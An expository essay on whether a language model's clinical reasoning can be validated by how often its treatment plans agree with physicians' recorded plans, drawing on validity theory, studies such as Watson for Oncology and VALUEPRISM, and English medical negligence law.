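# Whether a language model's clinical reasoning can be validated by agreement with physicians' treatment plans

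## The inference from agreement to sound reasoning

Researchers test large language models on many medical tasks, including answering licensing-exam questions, diagnosing patients from written cases, and planning treatment once the diagnosis is known. Treatment plans are hard to grade because real patients, unlike exam questions, don't come with an answer key. Many research teams therefore use the treatment recorded in the patient's medical record as the correct answer. They give a model the facts of each case, ask it for a plan, and count how often the plan matches what the patient's own physicians did. They then treat a high count as evidence that the model reasons well.

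The *recorded plan* is the treatment, tests, referrals and follow-up that a patient's clinicians documented. *Agreement*, or concordance, is the share of cases in which the model's plan matches the recorded plan under a stated rule. The *reference standard* is whatever a research team treats as the right answer, which in an agreement study is the recorded plan. Whether agreement is good evidence of sound reasoning depends on several assumptions that the match rate does not test.

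### What the model receives and what it returns

The input may be a vignette (a short case description trimmed to the relevant facts), a summary of a published case report, or notes from a hospital's electronic records. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) used hospital notes in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. They took the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, to each question in MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Then they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten progress notes with the same drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan", where clinicians write their conclusions and next steps. They treated the clinicians' decision as the right answer.

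The model's output ranges from a single letter to several paragraphs of recommendations with reasons. Some teams score the reasons as well. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews test sets including MedR-Bench, which has 1,453 patient cases, 496 of them about treatment planning, and comes with reference reasoning taken from case reports. Agreement can therefore mean agreement on the plan or on the *considerations*, meaning the findings, risks, preferences and constraints that someone weighs in choosing it.

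A treatment plan includes more than the choice of drug. *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical 44-year-old man with newly diagnosed high blood pressure. His clinician has to choose among three leading drugs, decide how much change in diet and exercise to ask for, and find out whether he would rather try those changes a little longer before taking a tablet. He also needs to learn to check his own blood pressure, see a nurse in two weeks and see a clinician in two months. Some of this will end up in the record, but the record may well omit whether he wanted to wait and whether anyone asked him.

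Cook and colleagues call the thinking behind a treatment plan *management reasoning*. Clinicians combine clinical information, preferences, medical knowledge and circumstances to decide on one patient's treatment, further testing, follow-up and share of limited resources. Cook, Sherbino and Durning (2018), in *Management reasoning*, a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, set out five ways this differs from diagnosis, including that management changes over time and is the work of a team. Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019) developed the comparison in *Management Reasoning*. Clinicians can usually establish whether a diagnosis is correct, whereas a patient typically has several reasonable management options. The patient's preferences and the clinic's resources should not influence the diagnosis, but they nearly always shape the plan. A diagnosis can apply to a single moment, while everyone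 expects a plan to change as the patient gets better or worse.

Marking against one correct answer suits diagnosis fairly well, but in management it treats one defensible option as the only right one. It also leaves out the conversation between clinician and patient. In *Management Reasoning*, Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) analysed ten videos of staged consultations and concluded that clinicians and patients construct a plan together. A model that receives only the finished note has no part in that exchange.

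### An invented patient

A fictional case illustrates the difficulty. A 78-year-old man has high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke by allowing clots to form in the heart. He has fallen four times in the past year, and eight months ago he spent a week in hospital with bleeding from the stomach. His doctor has to decide whether to start an anticoagulant, a drug that makes clots less likely and bleeding more likely. The patient says, with some wavering, that he fears another bleed more than a stroke.

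The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends judging stroke risk with a points score called CHA2DS2-VASc. Its 2021 guideline and its *Atrial fibrillation* quality standard both treat a score of two or more as indicating a need for anticoagulation. This man scores three, two for his age and one for his blood pressure, which favours starting the drug. But NICE also asks clinicians to let the patient's risk profile and preferences guide the choice. It asks them to explain that the benefit outweighs the bleeding risk for most people, and it deals separately with people whose bleeding risk is raised. His recent bleed and his own wishes are therefore legitimate reasons to hold off.

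GPnotebook's *Anticoagulation in paroxysmal AF*, a reference page for general practitioners, repeats the guideline's rule that clinicians should not withhold anticoagulation solely because of age or risk of falls. One doctor could defend starting the drug and another could defend withholding it, but a doctor who withheld it only because the patient falls would reach a defensible plan for a reason that the guideline excludes.

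### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity is a property of what scores mean rather than of the test itself, so people need to support the conclusions they draw from a score and the actions they take because of it. Suppose a model agrees with a hospital's physicians in 80% of cases. Concluding that the model usually writes what those physicians write requires little further evidence, but concluding that it reasons well about treatment requires much more.

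The usual vocabulary for that support comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A test has *content validity* if its items fairly sample the subject the tester cares about. Health test sets can fall far short of this. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) classified 18,707 questions from six public test sets of consumer health questions. Only 4.6% explicitly concerned older adults and 5.5% the management of chronic disease, although chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to US doctors' offices. A model could do very well on those test sets even if very few of the questions concerned anyone like the 78-year-old.

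*Criterion validity* is how well scores track an independent measure of the thing of interest, called the criterion. Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA this way against hospital notes. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the matched real cases. Llama 3 scored 54% and 48%, so the model that did better on the exam did worse on the real cases. Both models are now old, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, so these results don't show how well current systems would do. The design is still instructive because its measure of real-world skill was itself agreement with what clinicians had written down.

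*Construct validity* becomes the issue when investigators accept no criterion or body of content as fully defining the quality they want to measure, such as anxiety. They then have to ask what accounts for differences in scores and gather evidence against rival explanations. Messick treated evidence about content and criteria as part of construct validation. Clinical reasoning also raises this issue because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, medical educators have no agreed definition of it. Their working definition is roughly integrating and updating information across time and sources to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem and to reach defensible decisions. It does not require those decisions to match another clinician's.

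Cronbach and Meehl also warned that the criterion used to check a test may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychologist suspects that counting the dots in a test figure is a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks this against psychiatrists' ratings. One psychiatrist, asked why he rated a rather easy-going patient as rigid, recalls that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter. In an agreement study, the treating physician's plan is the criterion, so it needs the same scrutiny as the model's plan.

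Messick also described construct-irrelevant easiness, in which stray clues in the material allow people to answer correctly without the skill being tested. If the 78-year-old's notes already mention an appointment at the anticoagulant clinic, a model can produce the physician's plan without weighing anything. Researchers who study language models usually call this *leakage*.

### Why researchers use agreement anyway

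Agreement with physicians' plans is cheap to measure, which matters a lot when new models appear every few weeks. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of scoring medical models. Automatic scoring against fixed answers costs little and is easy to repeat, but it mostly checks the final answer. Expert clinicians can judge the reasoning and the potential for harm, but their time is too expensive for them to review every version of every model. Hospital records already contain a plan for each patient, so nobody has to pay a panel to write one.

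The patients are also real. Exam vignettes contain little beyond the information needed to answer the question, whereas Alaa and colleagues found that hospital notes mention far more medical concepts, many of them irrelevant to the decision. Ren and colleagues built a test called MR-Bench from hospital data, and the models they tried did markedly worse on it than on exams. A test that uses actual records can expose this weakness, which exams miss.

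Measuring agreement also catches gross errors. If a model recommended only aspirin to prevent a stroke in the 78-year-old, against the guideline, few competent physicians would agree. If a hospital's physicians agreed with one another in, say, 70% of cases and a model agreed with them in 5%, honest differences of opinion could hardly explain the gap. In this respect, very low agreement is easier to interpret than high agreement.

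There is a respectable precedent for first checking a test against fallible judges. Cronbach and Meehl recall that the Binet scale, an early intelligence test, first won acceptance because children's scores tended to match their teachers' judgments. If they hadn't matched, psychologists would have thrown the test out. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would believe the test and look for what had distorted the teachers' view. The test needed other kinds of evidence to earn that trust, and an agreement study of a language model is still at the first stage.

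### The argument written out

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposed that anyone who interprets a score should set out the whole argument from the test responses to the conclusion and any use of it, and state the assumptions explicitly. Validation then means checking whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for medical educators, divides Kane's argument into scoring an observation, generalising from the score to performance across the test setting, extrapolating to the real world, and drawing implications for a decision. It advises looking for evidence where the assumptions are most questionable.

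For a language model and a recorded plan, the argument has five premises.

1. The recorded plan was good. Suppose the 78-year-old's doctor withheld the anticoagulant through an oversight, or in the mistaken belief that falls settle the matter. A model that matches this plan has matched a mistake.

2. A different plan is worse. If starting the drug was just as defensible, a model that started it loses the point without having reasoned any worse. Courts have tests for whether a plan was reasonable, but a match rate applies none of them.

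3. The score reflects agreement on the decisions that matter. A model might match the physician on the blood pressure tablets, the blood tests and the follow-up appointment, and differ on the anticoagulant. Item by item, that is three out of four. Some matches are also luck, which statistics such as kappa try to subtract.

4. The same plan, or the same listed considerations, means the same reasoning. The doctor may withhold the drug because of the stomach bleed and the patient's wishes, and the model because of the falls. Two lists that both contain falls, bleeding and preference can still hide opposite views about which of them decides the case. Jiang and colleagues make a related point about MedR-Bench: it compares a written rationale with a reference, and cannot establish that the stated steps produced the answer.

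5. That reasoning was not merely copied. A model trained on a great deal of medical text could pick up that notes about frail people who fall tend to end without an anticoagulant, and supply the usual ending. It would do the same if the bleed had never happened, so changing that one fact is an obvious test. Humans are not immune. In their videos of staged consultations, Cook and colleagues saw physicians "parroting a plan" without understanding the reasons for it.

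If all five premises hold, the model reasons well, at least on cases like the ones in the study. If patients have several reasonable options, the match rate understates how many of the model's plans were acceptable. If the model copies or picks up leaked clues, the match rate overstates how well it reasons. Both errors can occur in the same study. Collecting more cases of the same kind, say ten thousand instead of two hundred, makes the match rate more precise but does little to support the premises.

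Hospitals and developers usually want to go from "the model reasons well" to "we can rely on it". Kane treats that as a separate step. Validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use based on it, and anyone who judges a use has to examine its consequences, which for the 78-year-old means strokes and bleeds. A model could reason impeccably from his notes and still be unsafe to rely on, because nobody has yet recorded that he fell last night and hit his head. A hospital might also sensibly use a model without showing that it reasons at all, if the model only flags plans that depart from local practice so that a colleague takes a second look.

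## What the recorded plan is evidence of

Premise 1, that the recorded plan was good, is easy to accept but hard to check. A medical record is good evidence of what a clinician wrote down, weaker evidence of what the clinician intended or what the patient received, and even weaker evidence of what the clinician should have done.

Suppose the fictional 78-year-old's record shows no anticoagulant. The doctor may have overlooked it, held a mistaken belief about falls, or followed the custom of the practice. The doctor may have recommended the drug and the patient refused it. In a country where patients pay for their own medicines, he may not have been able to afford it. Or the doctor may have watched him fumble with a pill box, concluded that he would muddle his doses, and written nothing about it. Only some of these cases involve good care, but a model that leaves out the drug matches the recorded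 plan in all of them.

### Local custom and the choice of physicians

The treatment patients receive can depend heavily on where they live. In *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973) divided Vermont into 13 areas according to which hospitals residents used, and compared how often surgeons performed common operations. The age-adjusted rate of tonsil removal ranged from 13 to 151 per 10,000 people. Rates of throat infection are unlikely to differ twelvefold between neighbouring parts of one small state. Wennberg later used the term *unwarranted variation* for differences that illness, medical evidence and patients' preferences cannot explain.

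If the patients in the two areas were alike, surgeons in at least one area were operating on too many people or too few, but the rates don't show which. A model that seldom recommended the operation would look sound to researchers using records from the low-rate area and unsound to those using records from the high-rate area.

Specialists also differ when they answer identical questions. For *Comparison Between Oculoplastic Surgeons and Two Large Language Models*, Hui, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the same questionnaire to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17 surgeons who treat thyroid eye disease, an autoimmune condition that inflames the tissues around the eyes. Ten surgeons described how they inject a steroid near the eye, with doses from 5 to 40 mg and courses of one to three injections. GPT-5 proposed 10 mg every two weeks for three injections. Only one of the ten surgeons described the same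 dose, schedule and injection site. GPT-5's plan would therefore match the recorded treatment only if the test patients were that surgeon's. Hui and colleagues sensibly describe their results as measures of agreement, not clinical accuracy.

IBM ran into the same difficulty with Watson for Oncology, a program it sold to hospitals in several countries in the 2010s. Oncologists entered a patient's details, and the program sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. In 2017 and 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported that the training relied on invented cases and on the preferences of a few specialists for each type of cancer.

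IBM and its partner hospitals defended the program largely with concordance rates. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, reported 93% agreement on 638 patients in Bengaluru, India. They compared the program with the hospital's tumour board, a group of specialists who agree on a treatment recommendation for each cancer patient. They counted a match if the program listed the board's choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration". Agreement with the board's original decisions was 73%. The board then reviewed the disputed cases again, without seeing the program's advice, because some of its decisions were by then a couple of years old and treatment had changed. Agreement rose to 93% when the board's updated decisions became the reference standard for the same patients.

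Other hospitals got very different results. Lee and colleagues (2018) found that the program's recommended treatment matched what doctors had done for about half of 656 South Korean patients with colon cancer. In China, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer and 12% for stomach cancer. Ross and Swetlitz reported that a Danish hospital dropped the program after its oncologists agreed with it in only about a third of cases.

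The gap between the ovarian and stomach cancer results probably reflects differences in local practice more than differences in the quality of the program's reasoning. Chinese oncologists often treat stomach cancer with S-1, an oral chemotherapy drug that is common in East Asia but that US regulators have not approved, so specialists in New York had little reason to teach the program to suggest it. Neither the 12% agreement on stomach cancer nor the 93% agreement on breast cancer in Bengaluru shows how well either side treated the disease, because each hospital measured only how closely its own doctors' choices resembled those of a few specialists in New York. Anyone who reports that a model agrees with "physicians" therefore needs to say which physicians, and why their choices should be the standard.

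### Facts that never reach the record

Physicians also know things about their patients that they don't write down. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a trial around this gap, covering 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in early 2025. A community health worker, a non-physician with a three-year diploma, saw each patient first and drafted a plan. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the treatment, and later judged both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

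Academic physicians who had never met the patients also read the notes for 59 of them. Abaluck and colleagues chose these 59 because the clinic physician had rated the first draft as especially harmful or had seen a large difference between the two versions. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the unassisted plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the assisted plans. For the same patients, the clinic physicians found a drop of less than 4 points, which could easily be chance.

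Much of the gap seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academic readers expected more benefit from this than the clinic physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues offer two explanations. The academic readers had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term danger. Or the clinic physicians may have learned from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment wouldn't work or wasn't what the patients had come for. The notes look the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the treating physician's plan needs correcting or deserves deference.

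The trial also gives some idea of the effect of better notes. Abaluck and colleagues kept the health workers' plans but replaced their descriptions of symptoms and examination findings with the physician's, then ran the model again. For laboratory tests, suggestions that would bring the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and suggestions that would take it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Across all types of advice, the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would take the plan further from the physician's. The researchers could not tell whether the model interpreted the findings differently from the physicians or whether the physicians' notes were also incomplete.

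Even when the record contains the facts, how they are presented to a model can change its agreement score a great deal. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) used the records of 80 patients at a Berlin heart centre with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The hospital's heart team, a group of cardiologists, surgeons and other specialists, had sent 56 of them for a new valve delivered through a catheter and 24 for surgery. The models had to choose between the same two options, and the researchers scored their agreement with the team using kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A program that always answered "catheter" would match the heart team in 70% of cases but have a kappa of 0.

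On the original discharge letters and test reports, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached a kappa of 0.22. Adding a summary of the European treatment guideline to the prompt raised this to 0.40 but hardly improved the other models. Most models did much better on short case summaries prepared by physicians, and with both these summaries and the guideline, the best kappa was 0.63. These models are now old, and current ones would probably handle long hospital documents better. The comparison is still useful because the patients and the heart team's decisions were the same throughout. A low score on raw records may be due as much to trouble finding the relevant facts as to poor judgement about them.

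The higher scores also need careful interpretation, because the study team wrote the summaries by filling in a template of the characteristics that the heart team records at its meetings. Physicians had therefore already decided which facts mattered, which is a large part of clinical reasoning. A simple flowchart based on the guideline did as well on these summaries as the best language models, so reaching a kappa of 0.63 does not require much more than following a rule. As for premise 1, Roeschl and colleagues checked the heart team's decisions and found no substantial departures from the guideline, but they acknowledge that such decisions are partly subjective.

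### Telling a mistake from a good reason

If physicians often have good reasons that nobody records, a researcher can't call a plan mistaken just because it looks wrong in the record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) addressed this problem in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They studied how physicians decided whom to test for a heart attack (a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart), using all 246,265 emergency visits to one large, top-ranked hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm on two-thirds of the data to predict the test results, using only information available at the time of the decision. In the remaining third, they looked for groups of patients whom physicians had tested despite a low predicted risk or left untested despite a high one. They then checked what happened to the patients, rather than assuming that the algorithm was right.

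Let X be what the data contain and Z what only the physician can see, such as how ill the patient looks. The true probability of a blockage is b(X, Z), and the physician's estimate of it is h(X, Z). Physicians should test when b is above a threshold t, which depends on the costs and benefits of testing and treatment. They actually test when h is above t − v, where v increases with what they gain from testing, such as fees. If their estimates are accurate (h = b), they can err only by testing too many people. Finding patients they wrongly left untested is therefore evidence that they misjudged the risk.

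A decision not to test is hard to judge from the record, because the physician may have seen something reassuring that wasn't written down. But if physicians had good grounds for leaving a group of patients untested, few of those patients should go on to have heart trouble.

Within 30 days, untested patients with a high predicted risk had serious cardiac events at rates well above the level at which existing guidelines call for testing, and a third of those events led to death. It is unlikely that the physicians had seen the danger and judged these patients unfit for invasive treatment, because a large fraction of them had not even had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and painless recording of the heart's electrical activity. The same physicians also tested too many people at low risk. Testing as a whole looked worthwhile, at $89,714 for each year of life gained, but 62% of the tests cost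 more than $150,000 per year of life.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer backed this up with a natural experiment. Some shifts of emergency staff test more than others, and which shift a patient gets depends on when they happen to arrive. Across all patients, arriving during one of the highest-testing shifts made no detectable difference to health. But high-risk patients who arrived during such a shift were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of 32%.

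The researchers' main algorithm had no access to ECG tracings, which physicians can see. When the researchers added the tracings for the patients who had them, the estimated risk fell for 97.5% of those patients, including all the untested patients who had seemed to be at highest risk. An analyst who compared the physicians' decisions with the main algorithm alone would have mistaken some sensible decisions not to test for errors.

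### Twenty-four AI systems and 200 visits

In a 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues compared physicians with AI systems on a larger range of decisions. They gave 24 systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States and asked each for a plan, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026). They then priced every test and referral at the 2026 rates of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people.

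The physicians' plans cost an average of $97 per visit. The 20 general-purpose systems' plans averaged $314, with individual systems ranging from $209 to $599, according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Tests accounted for $176 of the $314, compared with $71 of the physicians' $97, and extra referrals made up the rest of the difference. The systems built for medicine did not recommend less care. The totals exclude the price of medicines, according to the Russian news site Hi-News.ru's *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?* (2026), although the systems also recommended nearly twice as many new drugs as the physicians did.

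The largest difference came from the 66.5% of visits at which the physician ordered no tests. The AI plans added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, depending on the system, often a standard set such as a blood count, cholesterol and thyroid function. Telling the systems to save money lowered the cost of their plans, but even with the most frugal instructions the plans cost 1.4 times as much as the physicians'. Agreement is also an odd measure of testing decisions, because a program that never ordered a test would match the physicians in about two-thirds of visits.

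Aran thinks the systems order too much, and he warns of "defensive medicine at scale". Defensive medicine means ordering tests mainly to avoid being sued. Other research fits his view. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with physicians on whether patients needed a clinic visit, tests or a referral, and found that most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, suggested further scans for several cancer patients and never recommended palliative treatment.

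On the other hand, some of the physicians may have tested too little. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans included orders that clinical guidelines support but the physician had left out. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's results make it quite plausible that physicians miss people who need a test. The systems also worked from notes alone, whereas a physician can often rule out a problem by examining the patient. Without an exam, a system may reasonably order a blood test that could still be a waste of money in the clinic.

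Nobody can settle this from the notes, because they came from MTSamples, a public collection of sample notes that does not record what happened to the patients afterwards. One way to find out would be to test everyone with relevant symptoms, whatever the physician or the AI system advised, and see whose choices picked out the patients who were ill. The researchers in Kano did this on a small scale, offering tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients whose symptoms and age or sex made the test relevant.

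Physicians tested too few patients for anaemia, and most of the tests added on the language model's advice went to patients without it. About 10.9% of the eligible patients had results consistent with anaemia, and physicians had ordered no test for the great majority of them. With the model's advice, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, of which one was positive (3.7%). Testing everyone with symptoms would have yielded about 11%. The model was more useful for malaria. Health workers had wanted to test 54% of patients and physicians tested 24%, but only 2.6% had the disease. The model's advice removed 30 negative tests, but a health worker who misapplied the advice also dropped one positive test.

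For visits like the 200 in the NEJM AI study, researchers could randomly choose which clinicians see the AI system's suggested tests, then count the illnesses the extra tests uncover, the false alarms, and the further procedures those false alarms lead to. A positive test result matters only if treatment then helps, so a fuller comparison would follow patients for longer.

### Whether errors cancel out

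If physicians' occasional mistakes are random, they generally don't matter much in an agreement study with hundreds of cases. Suppose each decision has two options, the recorded plan is wrong in a proportion e of cases, and the model is right in a proportion a. The model and the plan agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With physicians wrong 10% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time will agree with them in 82% of cases, and a model that is right 80% of the time will agree in 74%. Both scores understate the model's accuracy, but the better model still scores higher, and anyone who knew the physicians' error rate could calculate the true figures.

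When physicians share a mistake, measuring agreement with their plans can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 emergency patients are having heart attacks without chest pain, and that physicians reliably send such patients home untested but decide correctly about the other 900. A model that copies the physicians in every case is right about 900 patients and scores 100% agreement, while a model that is right about all 1,000 scores 90%. A sample of 100,000 similar patients would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

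The example is invented, but Mullainathan and Obermeyer found similar errors. The risk model that best predicted whom physicians would test was much simpler than the one that best predicted who had a blockage. Physicians gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack and over-tested patients with chest pain in particular.

Pooling records from many hospitals would dilute each hospital's habits, such as a preference for a particular drug or frequent tonsil removal, but it would not remove mistakes that are common across the profession. A language model trained on physicians' writing may well have picked up some of these mistakes, and each one it shares with the physicians raises its agreement score.

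## When a reasonable plan differs from the recorded one

Suppose two models, A and B, each match the recorded plan in 70 of 100 cases. Specialists could defend all 30 of model A's other plans, but all 30 of model B's would have harmed the patient. Both models score 70%, which compares their reasoning fairly only if premise 2 holds, meaning that a plan that differs from the recorded one is worse.

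A *reasonable plan* is one that competent clinicians could defend for this patient on the information available. Two plans for the fictional 78-year-old could differ in at least four ways:

- **Equivalent options.** One doctor checks his blood pressure in two weeks and another in three. Nothing about him favours either.
- **Different weighting of values.** Two doctors expect the same benefits and harms from an anticoagulant, but disagree about how much his fear of bleeding should count against the risk of a stroke.
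- **Different readings of uncertain evidence.** Two doctors agree about what matters to him, but disagree about how likely he is to bleed again eight months after the last time.
- **Plain error.** A doctor misses the stomach bleed in the notes, or prescribes aspirin alone to prevent a stroke.

Only an error counts against whoever made the plan, but the plan alone often doesn't show whether a difference is an error, as with the missing anticoagulant in the 78-year-old's record.

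### How courts tell a different plan from a negligent one

Judges have long had to decide whether a doctor who departed from colleagues' practice was negligent. The usual test in English law comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) recounts that the judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree. That body can be small. *Trumping Bolam* (Mulheron, 2010) cites a case in which 11 specialist spinal surgeons were enough. For the 78-year-old, starting the anticoagulant and withholding it would probably both pass, because responsible doctors could testify for either, but aspirin alone probably wouldn't.

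*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) concerned the limits of this protection. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. A senior doctor failed to come when nurses called her about two alarming episodes, and after a third, Patrick's heart stopped and he suffered severe brain damage. A breathing tube would have prevented this, but the doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The court therefore had to decide whether a competent doctor could have chosen not to insert the tube. Five experts said any competent doctor would have inserted it, and three said it would have been inappropriate.

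The trial judge had some sympathy with the argument that leaving out the tube was illogical, but did not think he could substitute his own view for the experts'. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld his decision. It added that a judge may reject expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", though this would seldom happen. If researchers had used the majority view of those eight experts as their reference standard, they would have marked the other three wrong, along with any model that agreed with those three.

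*Hucks v Cole* (1968) is one of the rare cases in which a court found a doctor negligent despite expert support. He had not given penicillin to a patient with septic patches on her skin, although he knew that they contained organisms that could cause blood poisoning. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same. The court ruled against him because the danger was grave, the precaution was cheap and easy, and the reasons for omitting it were unsound. Similarly, it would be hard to defend starting the 78-year-old on an anticoagulant without a cheap tablet to protect his stomach, even if some colleagues do that.

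A plan can pass these tests whatever reasoning produced it. In *Bolitho*, the doctor never went to see the boy during those episodes, and expert witnesses later supplied the arguments against the tube. The tests therefore suit premise 2, which is about plans, but passing them doesn't show that a doctor or a model reasoned well.

Sometimes experts disagree because the evidence is limited. In the UK Supreme Court case *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not offered anti-inflammatory drugs to a man with fluid around his heart because the man said he was not in pain and the diagnosis was unclear. The man died the day after leaving hospital. One expert said that doctors usually prescribe the drugs even without pain, because reducing the inflammation reduces the fluid. Another saw no benefit without pain and cited the man's history of stomach trouble as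 a reason against the drugs. No clinical trial had settled the question, and the trial judge found neither view unreasonable.

Differences over values need another approach. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician did not tell a diabetic woman that there was a 9–10% chance of her baby's shoulders getting stuck during a vaginal birth. The obstetrician believed that most women told of this risk would ask for a caesarean, and that having one was not in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. A doctor who does not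 disclose such a risk cannot rely on other doctors' support as a defence, because differences in what doctors disclose may reflect only "divergent attitudes among doctors" to the respect they owe patients.

In *McCulloch*, the UK Supreme Court held that the *Bolam* test determines which treatments a doctor may consider reasonable options, and that the doctor must then explain those options so that the patient can choose. Doctors need not mention a treatment they consider unreasonable if a responsible body of colleagues agrees, even if other responsible doctors would offer it. Two patients with the same illness can therefore be told about different options without either doctor being negligent.

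If the doctor thinks it reasonable either to prescribe an anticoagulant for the 78-year-old or to leave it out, the patient should hear about the risk of stroke without the drug and of bleeding with it, and then decide. A good plan might be to offer the drug, explain the risks and, if he declines, raise it again in three months. The record of that visit may show only that he takes no anticoagulant. A researcher who compares drug lists would then count a model's offer of the drug as a disagreement, although the doctor may have done exactly what the model proposed. But if the notes record that the patient understood the risks and refused, a model that starts the drug anyway is wrong, no matter how many doctors would have recommended it.

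The legal standard has drawbacks as a way to grade models. Courts use it to decide whether a doctor was negligent, so a plan can meet it and still be clearly worse than another. Charles Foster also points out on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog that the standard is circular, because judges rely on clinicians' views of proper care while clinicians do what they think judges expect. If many doctors started to follow one language model, the treatments it tends to recommend could become accepted practice in much the same way.

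### Fifty dilemmas that divide physicians

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreements over values directly. Its test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 short cases, each with two options. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator and has severe bleeding in the brain. She could survive, perhaps with severe disability. Her parents want treatment to continue, some clinicians think it has become disproportionate, and the law permits either intensive care or comfort care.

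Each case brings at least two of four values into conflict: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). A language model drafted the cases, starting from published ones, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed, often because the choice depended mainly on medical evidence or the dilemma was contrived.

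Twenty-five US physicians then answered all 50 cases. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.244, much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the panel chose the same option. These figures don't measure how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice, because Chandak and colleagues deliberately chose cases without one widely accepted answer.

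The models were much more consistent. Chandak and colleagues gave each case to 12 models, ten times per model, at a setting that allows answers to vary. The median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. Models' answers did not vary more when physicians were more divided, and the correlation between a model's variability and the panel's disagreement averaged −0.005. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose between the two options, the models they retested still recommended one of them about 99% of the time.

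This doesn't mean a model should choose at random in a hard case. Each physician answered each case only once, so the comparison is between one model's repeated answers and single answers from 25 people. An individual physician might be just as consistent if asked ten times. The models' answers also usually covered the values on both sides before stating a choice.

Models' consistency matters for agreement scores. If physicians split 55 to 45 between two options and a model always picks the same one, whether it matches the recorded plan depends on which physician treated the patient. That disagreement among physicians also limits how high any model can score. Consistency matters in the clinic too. Chandak and colleagues point out that a patient can get a second opinion from another doctor, but a hospital that relies on one model may give all its patients advice with the same leaning.

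### Estimating priorities from choices

VALUEPRISM can also show which values a model or a physician tends to favour. For each option, reviewers recorded whether it promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). Subtracting the second option's number from the first's gives a difference, Δ, between −2 and 2 for each value. If p is the share of answers that favour the first option, the researchers look for the four weights, w, that best fit all the choices:

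log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

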